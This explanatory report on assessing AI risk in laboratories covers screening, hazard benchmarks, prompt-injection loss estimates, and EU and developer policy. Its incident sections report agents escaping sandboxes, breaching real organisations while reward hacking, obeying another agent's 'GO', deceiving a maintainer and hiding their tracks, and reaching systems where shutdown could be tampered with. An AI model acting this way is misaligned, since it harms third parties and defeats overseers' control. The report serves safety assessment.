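Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, give cloud laboratories as an example of a new business that complicates these controls. A licence officer can ask where a machine is going and who will use it. A cloud laboratory's machines stay in place, but the customer's instructions arrive from one country and the results may go to another. Whether a rule covers that exchange depends on how it treats services and data as well as goods.

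New companies may also not know that the controls apply to them, so rules that large exporters follow routinely may have no effect there. Brockmann and colleagues note that biotechnology now includes start-ups, universities and a do-it-yourself community alongside established firms, and their paper covers good practice in reaching such groups.

### Several imperfect checks

*Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), a paper in RAND's external publication series, describes DNA screening as one layer of a defence in which several imperfect safeguards make up for one another's weaknesses, so no single check has to stop everyone. According to the paper, these layers can reduce risk a great deal if suppliers adopt them broadly and consistently.

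An invented example shows why that condition matters. Suppose a malicious order has to pass three independent checks, which stop 60%, 50% and 50% of such orders. The chance of passing all three is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. That would produce the tenfold cut in M from the earlier example, from 0.2 to 0.02, even though no single check stops more than 60% of malicious orders.

If a quarter of suppliers do no checks and actors choose a supplier at random, the chance of getting an order through rises to 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25, or about 33%, and M falls only to 0.065. An actor who looks for a careless supplier will do better. Improving the checks at the best companies would then achieve less than persuading the remaining quarter to adopt ordinary checks.

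The checks may also fail together. If a customer check and a later review both rely on the same false document, the review adds almost no protection. Multiplying their failure rates would then make the defence look much stronger than it is.

Cost helps explain why adoption of screening is uneven. A company that receives 100,000 orders and flags 1% of them has to review 1,000, possibly none of them malicious. A large firm can employ specialists for this, but a small one may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't review orders. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* argues that such technical, economic and governmental differences build on one another over time, and that AI-enabled biological design worsens the problem. It recommends lowering the cost of participation and extending screening to more countries.

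An assessor therefore needs evidence about how well both the model and the barriers perform. Suppliers could agree to independent audits that use harmless test orders, and publish how many of these orders the checks caught and how long the reviews took. Without such figures, an assessor whose threat model assumes that screening reduces risk tenfold is guessing, and the guess matters more as models get better at the stages they can help with.

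## Assessing harm that nobody asked for

Someone planning harm has to get past suppliers, laboratory staff and screening. An agent working for an honest user is often past such checks already, because somebody has given it the access it needs for its job. The assessor therefore needs to know how often the system goes wrong, what it can access when it does, and whether anyone can stop it in time.

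### Misreading a physical scene

Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *LABSHIELD*, tested whether models can recognise danger in a laboratory and plan around it. They recorded scenes through four cameras on a robot, one on its head, one on its torso and one on each wrist, at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood (a ventilated enclosure for work that gives off vapours). The 164 tasks follow US workplace safety rules and range from picking up a single object to moving between parts of the laboratory. Each task has one of four levels of risk, which determines the correct response:

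- If the task is harmless, the robot may go ahead.
- If the risk is low, it should check first and correct any problem.
- If the risk is moderate, it should stop and alert a person.
- If the risk is high, it should refuse.

The team tested more than 30 models in two ways. The first used multiple-choice questions about the scene, the risks and the next step. The second was open-ended: a model had to list the dangers it could see, explain what might go wrong and write a plan. People with relevant training took the same tests.

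| | Multiple choice | Open answers | Moderate and high risks underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0 | 87.3 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2 | 51.2 | 26.5% |
| o3 | 78.5 | 48.5 | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 28.6% |

Models scored an average of 32 points lower on the open test than on multiple choice, while people scored only 5 points lower, so stricter marking explains little of the models' drop. Multiple-choice questions contain cues about what to look for, which a model wouldn't have at a real bench. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 tied on multiple choice but differed by almost ten points on the open test, so an assessor who used only multiple choice would have rated them equally safe.

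Much of the models' difficulty was in seeing the danger. The team scored each list of dangers by dividing the number of items it shared with the experts' list by the number that appeared on either list. People averaged 88% and the best model 38%. Models tended to overlook transparent glassware and focus on solid objects that stood out from the background. In further tests on two of the models, sharper pictures helped, and close views from the wrist cameras were especially informative.

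LABSHIELD measures written answers, and no robot carried out the plans. GPT-4o graded part of the open test, and its scores were probably too high. It gave its own plans 78.4 out of 100, but only 32.9% of them matched the experts' plans. Some of the plans that didn't match may have been safe alternatives. The models date from early 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### Knowing the rules but missing the hazard

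A model could fail these tests because it lacks knowledge of what is dangerous or because it can't identify what is in the picture. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*. Staging real accidents would be dangerous, so they generated pictures from written scenarios. A language model turned each scenario into a scene graph, a structured list of the objects, their condition and their relative positions. An image generator then drew the scene. The final set has 1,207 pictures, 37% of which show a hazard.

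Seven models had to decide whether each scene was hazardous. The study reports an F1 score, which combines precision (P, the share of the model's alarms that were correct) with recall (R, the share of real hazards it found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A model that finds every hazard without a false alarm scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.62 from the picture alone and 0.94 from the scene graph alone. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.86 and 0.96. The scene graphs in this comparison did not label anything as flammable or breakable, so the models had to infer the risk. They evidently had enough safety knowledge to do so when given an accurate description of the scene.

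Claude scored 0.86 when given both the picture and the scene graph, which was worse than with the scene graph alone. Asking it to write its own scene graph from the picture before deciding raised its score only from 0.62 to 0.70, because it made mistakes in the description. Gemini 3 Pro's score did not improve with this step.

The scores of 0.94 and 0.96 are upper limits, since no camera supplies a perfect description of a laboratory. Gemini's score from pictures may also be too high, because the team used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether the generated pictures matched their scenarios. They discarded almost 40% of the pictures, including some difficult but correct ones. GPT-5.2 Pro, the other model considered for this check, agreed with human reviewers only 21% of the time, compared with 63% for Gemini. For example, it treated a biological waste container as a hazard merely because it was there.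 Laboratory staff would soon ignore a monitor that raised alarms like this.

Training can improve hazard recognition. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a small model to describe the scene before judging it and to concentrate on the relevant part of the picture. On 21 real photographs, the number of hazards it found rose from one to seven out of 13, with no false alarms on the eight safe scenes. The sample is too small to show how well the method works in practice, and a person would still need to check for hazards alongside a monitor that misses six out of 13.

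### How one error spreads through a laboratory

Suppose the student's system from the food colouring experiment now has a camera and a robotic arm, and it fails to detect a clear glass beaker of water on the bench. If the system could only chat, it would give an incomplete description, which the student could correct by looking at the bench. Instead, it plans the arm's path without accounting for the beaker, so the arm hits it and spills water into two of the dye samples. The spectrophotometer measures the diluted samples accurately, and the system, which has no record of a spill, accepts the low readings and chooses its next concentrations to fit them.

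Every step after the first is reasonable given the information the agent had, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the problem. Repeating the measurements would confirm the wrong result.

A second check helps if it can fail in a different way from the first. If a model misses clear glass 5% of the time, and an independent sensor also misses it 5% of the time, both will miss it only 0.25% of the time. If the same model looks at the same picture twice, the miss rate may stay close to 5%. For the robot arm, a sensor that detects contact is a better second check than asking the model again.

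The number of misjudged risks also grows with the number of tasks. If one task in 100 carries a moderate or high risk, a laboratory's 10,000 tasks will include 100 of these. At the rates in LABSHIELD, GPT-5.2 would underestimate the risk in about 33 of them, and trained people in five or six. Many of these misjudgements would do no damage, but Anthropic designed its Model Hardware Standard to let agents operate several instruments in parallel, so one misjudgement could affect several machines before anyone notices.

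### Instructions planted by outsiders

Prompt injection can succeed even when the system reads everything correctly. Outsiders can plant instructions in images as well as in web pages and documents, because many models can read text in photographs and scans. Any check on incoming text therefore has to cover text in images too.

The danger depends on four things: the number of items the system reads (N), the share of them that contain a planted instruction (q), the chance that the model follows it (f), and the damage that the system's permissions then allow (D). The expected loss is

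N × q × f × D.

New inputs raise N, and new permissions raise D. Because the formula multiplies them, adding both has a much larger effect than the separate increases suggest. In an invented example, an office assistant has a q of one in 10,000 and an f of one in 100. A successful injection costs $100 to fix if the assistant can only draft replies, and $10,000 if it can also send messages and make payments.

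| What the assistant reads | Yearly loss if it only drafts | Yearly loss if it sends and pays |
|---|---|---|
| 200 company documents a day | $7 | $730 |
| 1,000 items a day, including web pages and outside email | $37 | $3,650 |

With five times as many items and a hundred times the damage, the expected loss is 500 times as large, even though the model is the same. The real increase would probably be greater because q would also rise, since outsiders can write web pages and emails more easily than they can alter company documents.

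Some permissions are also more dangerous in combination. An assistant that can both read private files and send messages can do serious damage after a single planted instruction, because it can leak those files to an outsider. An assistant with only one of these permissions either has no way to send the files out or has little to leak.

An assessor can measure f by planting harmless instructions, such as a request to add a particular word to a summary, and counting how often the system follows them. The assessor also needs to report how many attempts the outsider had, because even a system that follows only 1% of planted instructions has a 63% chance of following at least one in 100 independent attempts. The rate may also differ between web pages, documents and images, so an assessor who tests only web pages learns little about a system with a camera. Running the tests with and without the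 product's safeguards would show how much of the resistance comes from the model.

Agents can plant instructions as well as follow them. In July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent under test tried to place malicious instructions where other AI systems might read and carry them out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another test that month, in which an OpenAI agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on another company's systems. A second agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. The second agent wasn't an outsider in the usual sense, but the weakness was the same, because a message from a source with no authority changed what the first agent did. These cases don't provide a rate for prompt injection, but they suggest that an assessor should count messages from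 other agents among a system's inputs.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The exchange about "GO" was part of a much larger breach. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. However, they could install software through an internal service that was connected to the internet. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to get online, and also used the service to leave one another messages.

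From 10 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They were looking for solutions to the test. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the designers didn't intend. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

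Nobody had told the agent to attack Hugging Face, and the damage did not depend on malice. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it explored what it could do.

Impossible tasks seem to have contributed to the incident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded this kind of cheating, and that its rate had risen during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

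People had several chances to intervene. An OpenAI team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They had the service rebuilt and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). The account of May and June therefore rests mostly on OpenAI's own report.

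### Anthropic's three breached organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. Each model was supposed to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open.

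Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which is a poor estimate of how often an agent misbehaves when it can reach real targets. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs had an open connection or gave the model a reason to look beyond the fictional target. The rate among those runs could be far higher.

The three models behaved differently when they found evidence that their targets were real:

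- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
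- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic sees a possible sign that more advanced models respond better, but cautions that the comparison was not controlled. Each model faced a different scenario, and the research model stopped only after it had broken in. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that an agent has stayed within its limits.

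### AISI's 122 runs

AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. To find out the most the models could do, it allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). This difference is weaker evidence than it appears because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, in which one agent left accounts and instructions in public and later agents found and used them.

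In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, three days after the activity began.

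AISI had set up some runs incorrectly, which made the task seem impossible without going outside its scope. This explains only part of the behaviour, since agents also went outside the scope in some runs where they had everything they needed. No one had told the agents to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought models trained to behave well would need that instruction.

### Ability, access and conduct

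| Incident | Model ability | Network access | Agents' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Found and combined unknown software flaws | Closed except for one internal service | Pursued answers outside the task and accepted orders from other agents, though some refused to take part |
| Anthropic | Used basic techniques against weak security | Open by mistake | Varied between models once the targets looked real |
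| AISI | Kept up a long campaign involving false identities | Open on purpose | Deceived people to complete the task |

Closing the network would almost certainly have prevented the incidents at Anthropic and AISI. OpenAI had closed its network, apart from one service, but its agents were capable enough to get out anyway. A model's access therefore depends partly on its ability, so an assessor can't assume that a barrier that held against last year's model will hold against this year's.

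Less capable models could have caused Anthropic's incidents, because the break-ins relied on weak passwords and similar faults. Better conduct could have prevented harm in all three cases. At OpenAI, some agents with the same access read the message board, called the activity unethical and left. This is encouraging, but it also means that the same model can behave well in one run and badly in the next, so a few good runs are weak evidence that it will keep behaving well.

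How a model behaves depends partly on the system it runs in. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. This tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and standing instructions. OpenAI doesn't give the rates behind this ratio. A fall from 50% to 0.5% would leave about five attacks in every 1,000 runs, while a fall from 1% to 0.01% would leave about one in every 10,000. OpenAI also changed the harness and the instructions together, so the comparison can't show which made the difference.

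Musheno, writing for CSIS, points out that a model can be dangerous while doing exactly what its user wants, and can disobey without being dangerous. He interprets the Hugging Face breach as combining great ability with unwanted behaviour. To separate the two, an assessor could run one model on the same harmless tasks in a sealed copy of the internet, in eight versions that vary whether the network is open, whether the instructions state the limits, and whether the task has a solution. If agents stay within the limits only when the task is solvable, nobody should rely on them to do so when an experiment goes badly.

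### Keeping capability and permission apart

A system doesn't have to let its model do everything the model can do. *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2026) describes device control, sensing and safety as layers around the language model. A limit in one of these layers can hold even when the model is mistaken, misled or overreaching. Developers have four main ways to set such limits.

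A list of allowed actions blocks everything that is not on it. The list might let an agent read a spectrophotometer and fetch files from two named websites, but not send email. This slows down legitimate tasks that need something new, because a person has to review the request and update the list. The list also fails if an allowed action can serve another purpose. The software service at OpenAI was a permitted exception, and it became both the way out and a place to post messages. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, but the agents used it to contact people. AISI is now building finer controls on which parts of the network an agent can reach. Written rules in the model's instructions are a weaker version of the same idea, because a model can ignore a rule that no software enforces. They do help, since the two models that Sun and colleagues tested without explicit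 safety rules did substantially worse.

Staged approval lets the system carry out minor actions by itself but requires a person's approval for serious ones. LABSHIELD's four levels are a good pattern for this. The review time depends on how many actions need approval. If an agent takes 500 actions a day and each review lasts two minutes, reviewing them all takes almost 17 hours. Reviewing the most serious 5% takes 50 minutes, but work may stop overnight while the agent waits for an answer. Staged approval is weakest at deciding which actions are serious. If the model decides, it will let through the risks it underestimates, and GPT-5.2 underestimated a third of the moderate and high ones. Fixed rules based on the type of action, such as always requiring approval for heating, are safer. Reviewers may also start approving requests without reading them. And the approval has to arrive through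 a channel that no agent can write to, because otherwise the system will accept another agent's "GO" as approval.

Equipment limits restrict what a machine will do, whatever instructions it receives. A heater might have a maximum temperature, or an arm might stop when it meets resistance. These limits add almost no time to routine work, but they block legitimate experiments beyond the normal range until someone changes the settings. They also don't prevent a bad plan made of permitted steps. An arm that keeps to its speed limit can still pour from the wrong bottle. Software limits give no protection if the agent can change them, so who holds the permissions matters as much as the limits themselves. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) lists permissions and monitoring among the issues that Anthropic's standard raises for security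 teams.

An independent stop halts the system without the agent's cooperation. It needs a monitor to detect trouble and a person or system with the authority to act. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work. It may also be too slow, since an agent that acts every five seconds takes 360 actions in half an hour. OpenAI says it intends to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

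OpenAI reports that its current monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The monitor was not running on those tests. The estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, and the next incident may look different. Any shutdown mechanism also has to be out of the agents' reach. By 19 July, they had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, so they might have been able to tamper with a shutdown program that ran there.

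Stopping a laboratory is harder than stopping a program because a sudden halt can leave a heater on, a container open or a reaction half finished. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance what a safe resting state is for each machine. An assessor can test the shutdown process by having an agent break a harmless rule on purpose, then measuring the time until the last machine reaches its safe state. Reporting only the time until the first alert would understate how long the shutdown takes, because a robotic arm may still be moving at that point.

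## Deciding how much weight to give the model and the system

A temperature limit on one laboratory's heater protects only that laboratory. Another user can connect the same model to a heater with no limit, and most users will have no laboratory equipment. Before a developer releases a model, an assessor has to decide which of these uses to count. Researchers disagree about where to start, as do laws and company policies.

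### The case for starting with the model

The main reason to prioritize the model is that its weights can spread. A developer that publishes them can't take them back, and anyone who steals them gets them without the filters, permissions and staff that made the original product safer. Whoever holds the weights then decides which tools to connect, so a model that is safe only because it lacks a tool stops being safe when somebody adds that tool.

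Most actors couldn't afford to make the model themselves, so controlling it affects people who could easily assemble the rest of the system.

A limit on one product also does not restrict another. Suppose twenty companies build products on the same model, and each has an independent 5% chance of leaving out an important limit. A malicious user needs only one product that lacks such a limit, and the chance that at least one exists is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

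Testing models is also more practical, because there are far fewer models than products. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025) recommends that governments and developers first test for capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic, since testing for every possible accident or misdeed would be difficult. A developer can run these tests before it knows what its customers will build. But a short list of catastrophic capabilities leaves out more common harms, such as a stalker using a model to find the street where someone lives.

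These arguments don't justify testing a model without tools. If anyone can add tools later, the assessor needs to know what the model could do with them. The arguments are also a stronger reason to protect the weights than to rely on trained refusals, because someone with the weights may be able to train the refusals away.

### The case for starting with the system

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying the context in which people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may look like any other message about an urgent deadline, and the model writing it never receives the linked page or attachment that contains the harmful part. The model could therefore reliably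 refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

They make a similar argument about biology. Most questions someone would ask while working on a biological weapon are about general biology, so a model that could never help with such a weapon would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. They also argue that the difficult parts are obtaining materials and doing the physical work, because the information is already on the internet.

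Narayanan and Kapoor draw four practical conclusions:

- Most defences against misuse should be outside the model, where the harm would occur. Email scanners, for example, work whether a person or a model wrote the message.
- Assessors should measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to that from existing models and other technology.
- Adversarial testing should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, since the answer to whether someone can misuse a model is always yes.
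- Outsiders should lead this testing. A developer has little reason to build the most powerful attack system it can, because it might then have to admit that it was releasing a dangerous model.

They accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, and that models should refuse to produce it. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. A developer can still have its model refuse all nude images, because that hinders legitimate users much less than refusing all emails would. How broad a model-level safeguard can be therefore depends partly on how much harmless use it would block.

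Cullen (2024) agrees with many of these points in a reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, but objects to a blanket rule. Some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and developers need to work out which is which.

Perception and tools weaken the argument that a model lacks the context to judge a request. A chatbot that receives one typed request has little evidence of its purpose. An agent that writes an email, builds the page it links to and sends the message has much more, and a camera may show what somebody is really making. This information can help a model refuse as well as assist, although a malicious user still chooses what to show it.

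Evidence published since 2024 supports part of what they wrote about biology. Novices with a chatbot wrote much better plans than novices with only the internet, so the model was useful even though information was available online. The small effect in the laboratory trial fits their view that the physical steps are harder.

The system-first view is weakest for models with open weights. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a company hosting a model can monitor requests and later identify malicious accounts, which is easier than judging each request as it arrives because an account may have made hundreds of them. When people run a model on their own computers, the developer loses this safeguard. More of the protection then has to come from defences elsewhere, such as email scanners and checks on DNA orders.

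### Assessing the combination

Other researchers focus their assessment on the connected system. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that testing models one at a time can miss what they make possible together.

Wang, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating future pandemics*, apply this approach to protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. They propose five levels of integration between AI and biology:

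| Level | What the system does | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes basic predictions from a protein's sequence | Low to moderate |
| 2 | Accurately predicts more complex properties | Moderate |
| 3 | Designs new sequences for a chosen function | High |
| 4 | Combines design with learning from selected experiments | Very high |
| 5 | Designs, makes and tests proteins in a closed loop with minimal human oversight | Extremely high |

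Wang and colleagues report that systems at the highest level already existed in 2025. One completed several rounds of improving an enzyme in ten days, work that could have taken many months by traditional methods.

They also estimate that an automated system guided by AI could find thousands of working proteins a day, several orders of magnitude more than people working by hand without AI. The estimate multiplies the number of sequences tested by the share that work. With invented figures, for example, 10,000 tests a day with a 20% success rate would produce 2,000 working proteins a day, while 20 tests a day with a 1% success rate would produce one every five days. The automated system in this example is 10,000 times as fast because automation multiplies the number of tests by 500 and AI multiplies the success rate by 20.

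The framework draws attention to connections that a test of the model would miss, but its risk ratings are judgements. They don't account for who has the system or whether that person can get materials. A poor design program in an automated laboratory would count as level 5, while an excellent one used by a skilled team without automation might count only as level 3. The highest levels are the most worrying and also the hardest to test. As Wang and colleagues point out, confirming what a new design does often requires making it, which could be dangerous.

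Two other papers make the general case for assessing how the parts of a system connect. According to *From capability uplift to capability governance* (2026), no model, database or laboratory platform determines risk by itself, because risks and benefits come from how they connect. *Toward relational biosecurity* (2026) uses the term "compositional risk" for cases in which every part of a system follows the rules but the whole may be unsafe.

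Suppose a model passes its developer's tests, a robot stays within its manufacturer's limits and a supplier approves every order. A laboratory then connects all three so an agent can order ingredients and run experiments overnight. Each company has checked its own part, but nobody has checked whether the agent should be able to order ingredients and run experiments without asking anyone.

The model and the system should be assessed together, but testing every combination isn't feasible. There may also be no one who knows enough about both, because the developer may know little about a customer's laboratory and the laboratory's staff may know little about the model. Assessors therefore need a rule for choosing which combinations to test before release.

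### What European law counts

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems, but it takes tools into account in both. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means a risk that comes from the most advanced models and could affect the EU on a large scale.

The Act's recitals explain the reasons for its rules but don't impose duties. The European Commission's *Recital 110* says that systemic risk increases with a model's capabilities and reach. It lists other influences, including the model's "access to tools, novel or combined modalities". It also mentions "the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure".

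The EU AI Act's binding rule for classifying models gives tools less prominence. Article 51, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, covers models with high-impact capabilities and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Connecting a model to a laboratory after training does not change that number.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, these include the model's "input and output modalities", its autonomy and "the tools it has access to". The annex gives biological sequences as an example of a type of input or output, so "modality" covers more than pictures and sound. In its published answers about AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in such a designation. The Commission could therefore decide, case by case, to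 apply the stricter rules to a modest model with unusual tools.

In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that separating models from systems leaves a regulatory gap. The Act recognises systemic risk in models, but a system through which that risk causes harm may escape proper oversight unless it belongs to one of the Act's high-risk categories. An example might be a product that connects an approved model to a laboratory, if the product falls outside those categories.

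The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) partly closes this gap. It is voluntary, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories to that chapter must consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee them, the system's architecture, the software around the model and the computing power available when people use it.

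The Code also separates a model's capabilities from its "affordances", or what its situation allows it to do. The capabilities it lists include processing several modalities, using tools and controlling physical systems, while the affordances include access to tools, computing power and physical systems. Disconnecting a tool therefore removes the model's access to it but not the model's ability to use tools.

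Signatories to the Code must test models in the modalities relevant to each risk, so a text-only test would not be enough for a risk that depends on interpreting photographs. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code also requires tests to match both the capabilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects customers to use it, for example by changing the tools, scaffold and computing power.

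The Code requires companies to define risk tiers by the model's capabilities and makes other measures optional. If a company sets its tiers using tests without tools, a model could stay in the same tier after gaining the tools to control a laboratory. The tiers work only if "capability" means what the model can do with the tools an actor would have.

### How three developers draw the line

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of biological and chemical risk. A model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices with a basic technical background create known threats. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it "can be connected to tools and equipment" that complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention. Under this definition, a model could reach Critical because it can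 be connected to an AI-run laboratory, even if OpenAI never offered one.

Under OpenAI's framework, tests should approximate what a relevant attacker could achieve with the best available scaffolds. The framework covers agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier of capability, as well as significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model. OpenAI therefore starts with the model, but a change to the system can prompt a new assessment.

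Anthropic took a similar approach in the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its tests were meant to account for the resources a realistic attacker would have, including scaffolding, further training and expert instructions. The policy required a full reassessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements in training and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so these provisions may no longer apply.

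The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical levels by how much a model could help an actor cause severe harm. The company aims to test models with suitable scaffolding and other additions, so the results reflect the systems people are likely to build with those models.

None of these versions has a threshold for processing images or sound. These abilities matter only if they change what an actor can achieve. That is sensible because vision helps much more with some laboratory steps than with others. But a developer could test a multimodal model with text alone and find nothing in the threshold itself to suggest that the test was incomplete. The EU Code is clearer because it requires tests in the relevant modalities.

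### What the ChatGPT agent decision shows

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could research a subject online, operate a web browser by looking at the screen, run code and use information from connected applications. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology and chemistry. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as a precaution.

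A simple calculation shows why precaution can make sense when the evidence is uncertain. Let p be the chance that the system really is above the threshold, L the expected loss if the company then releases it without stronger safeguards, and c the cost of those safeguards, including the legitimate requests they block. If the safeguards would prevent the loss, they are worth having when

p × L > c.

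If the loss would be 500 times the cost of the safeguards, a chance of more than 0.2% is enough to justify them. If the safeguards would prevent only half the loss, the chance has to exceed 0.4%. Reasonable people could disagree about all three values, but a company that waited for proof would in effect require the chance to be close to 100%.

The decision is good evidence that OpenAI was willing to classify a model together with its tools, but poor evidence of how much the tools added, because OpenAI had also trained the model to use them. Separating the effect of the tools from that of the training would have required comparing the same model with and without the tools. Less than a month later, OpenAI also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High, again as a precaution, which suggests that its models were approaching the threshold even without ChatGPT agent's particular set of tools.

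Most of those tools were also easy to add to other models. Web search and code execution were already common, and developers could connect a browser themselves. An assessor who waited for ChatGPT agent before considering these tools would have underestimated what a competent user could do with earlier models. The release of ChatGPT agent should have changed the assessment only to the extent that the new model used the tools better, or that the product gave them to people who wouldn't have connected them on their own.

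### A rule for cheap and scarce tools

The assessor should assume that users have any tool they could easily add, and assess scarce tools separately for each type of actor who might get them. The assessor should also test the product with every tool it comes with, even one that is scarce elsewhere, such as a cloud laboratory, because customers don't have to find that tool themselves.

A tool can be scarce because of its price, but also because using it may take skill, permission, space or a way to avoid attracting attention. A police database, for example, may be free for an officer to use but unavailable to almost everyone else.

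| Tool | What an outsider needs | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, code or a phone camera | Almost nothing | In every relevant test |
| Improved scaffold | Some programming skill and a small computing budget | In every relevant test |
| Freely available biological design program | A computer and an agent or person able to run it | In every relevant biology test |
| Liquid-handling robot | About $16,000, materials, space and maintenance | Separately, for groups or individuals who could support it |
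| Cloud laboratory | A costly contract and the approval of its staff | Separately, for funded organisations and insiders |
| National phone or biometric records | Legal authority, an insider or a security breach | Separately, for states and others who could get access |

Some actors can easily afford a tool that others can't. The EU Code, in its rules on protecting models from theft, describes an outside attacker as comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. An assessor could define actors just as precisely when considering tools. A $16,000 robot would cost less than 2% of that group's budget, but a person with $1,000 couldn't buy one. The definition should cover more than money, because the group might still lack laboratory skills.

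The rule is easier to apply with a calculation. Suppose N actors have the cheap tools and each has a chance p of completing a harmful project. A scarce tool multiplies that chance by r, and a share a of the actors can get it. The expected number of successes is

N × p × (1 + a(r − 1)).

In the invented comparison of three systems, adding the automated laboratory to the strong model with images raised the chance of success fivefold, from 0.027 to 0.135. With 100 actors, the expected number of successes would be 2.7 if nobody had the laboratory, 2.8 if one actor did, and 5.4 if 25 did. Wider access to the laboratory would therefore double the expected number of successes without any change to the model.

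The one actor with the laboratory is five times as likely to succeed as any other, but the total of 2.8 makes the laboratory look unimportant. If that actor is a state or could cause much greater damage, an average across all 100 would hide the most important case. The assessor should report the result for each type of actor as well as the total.

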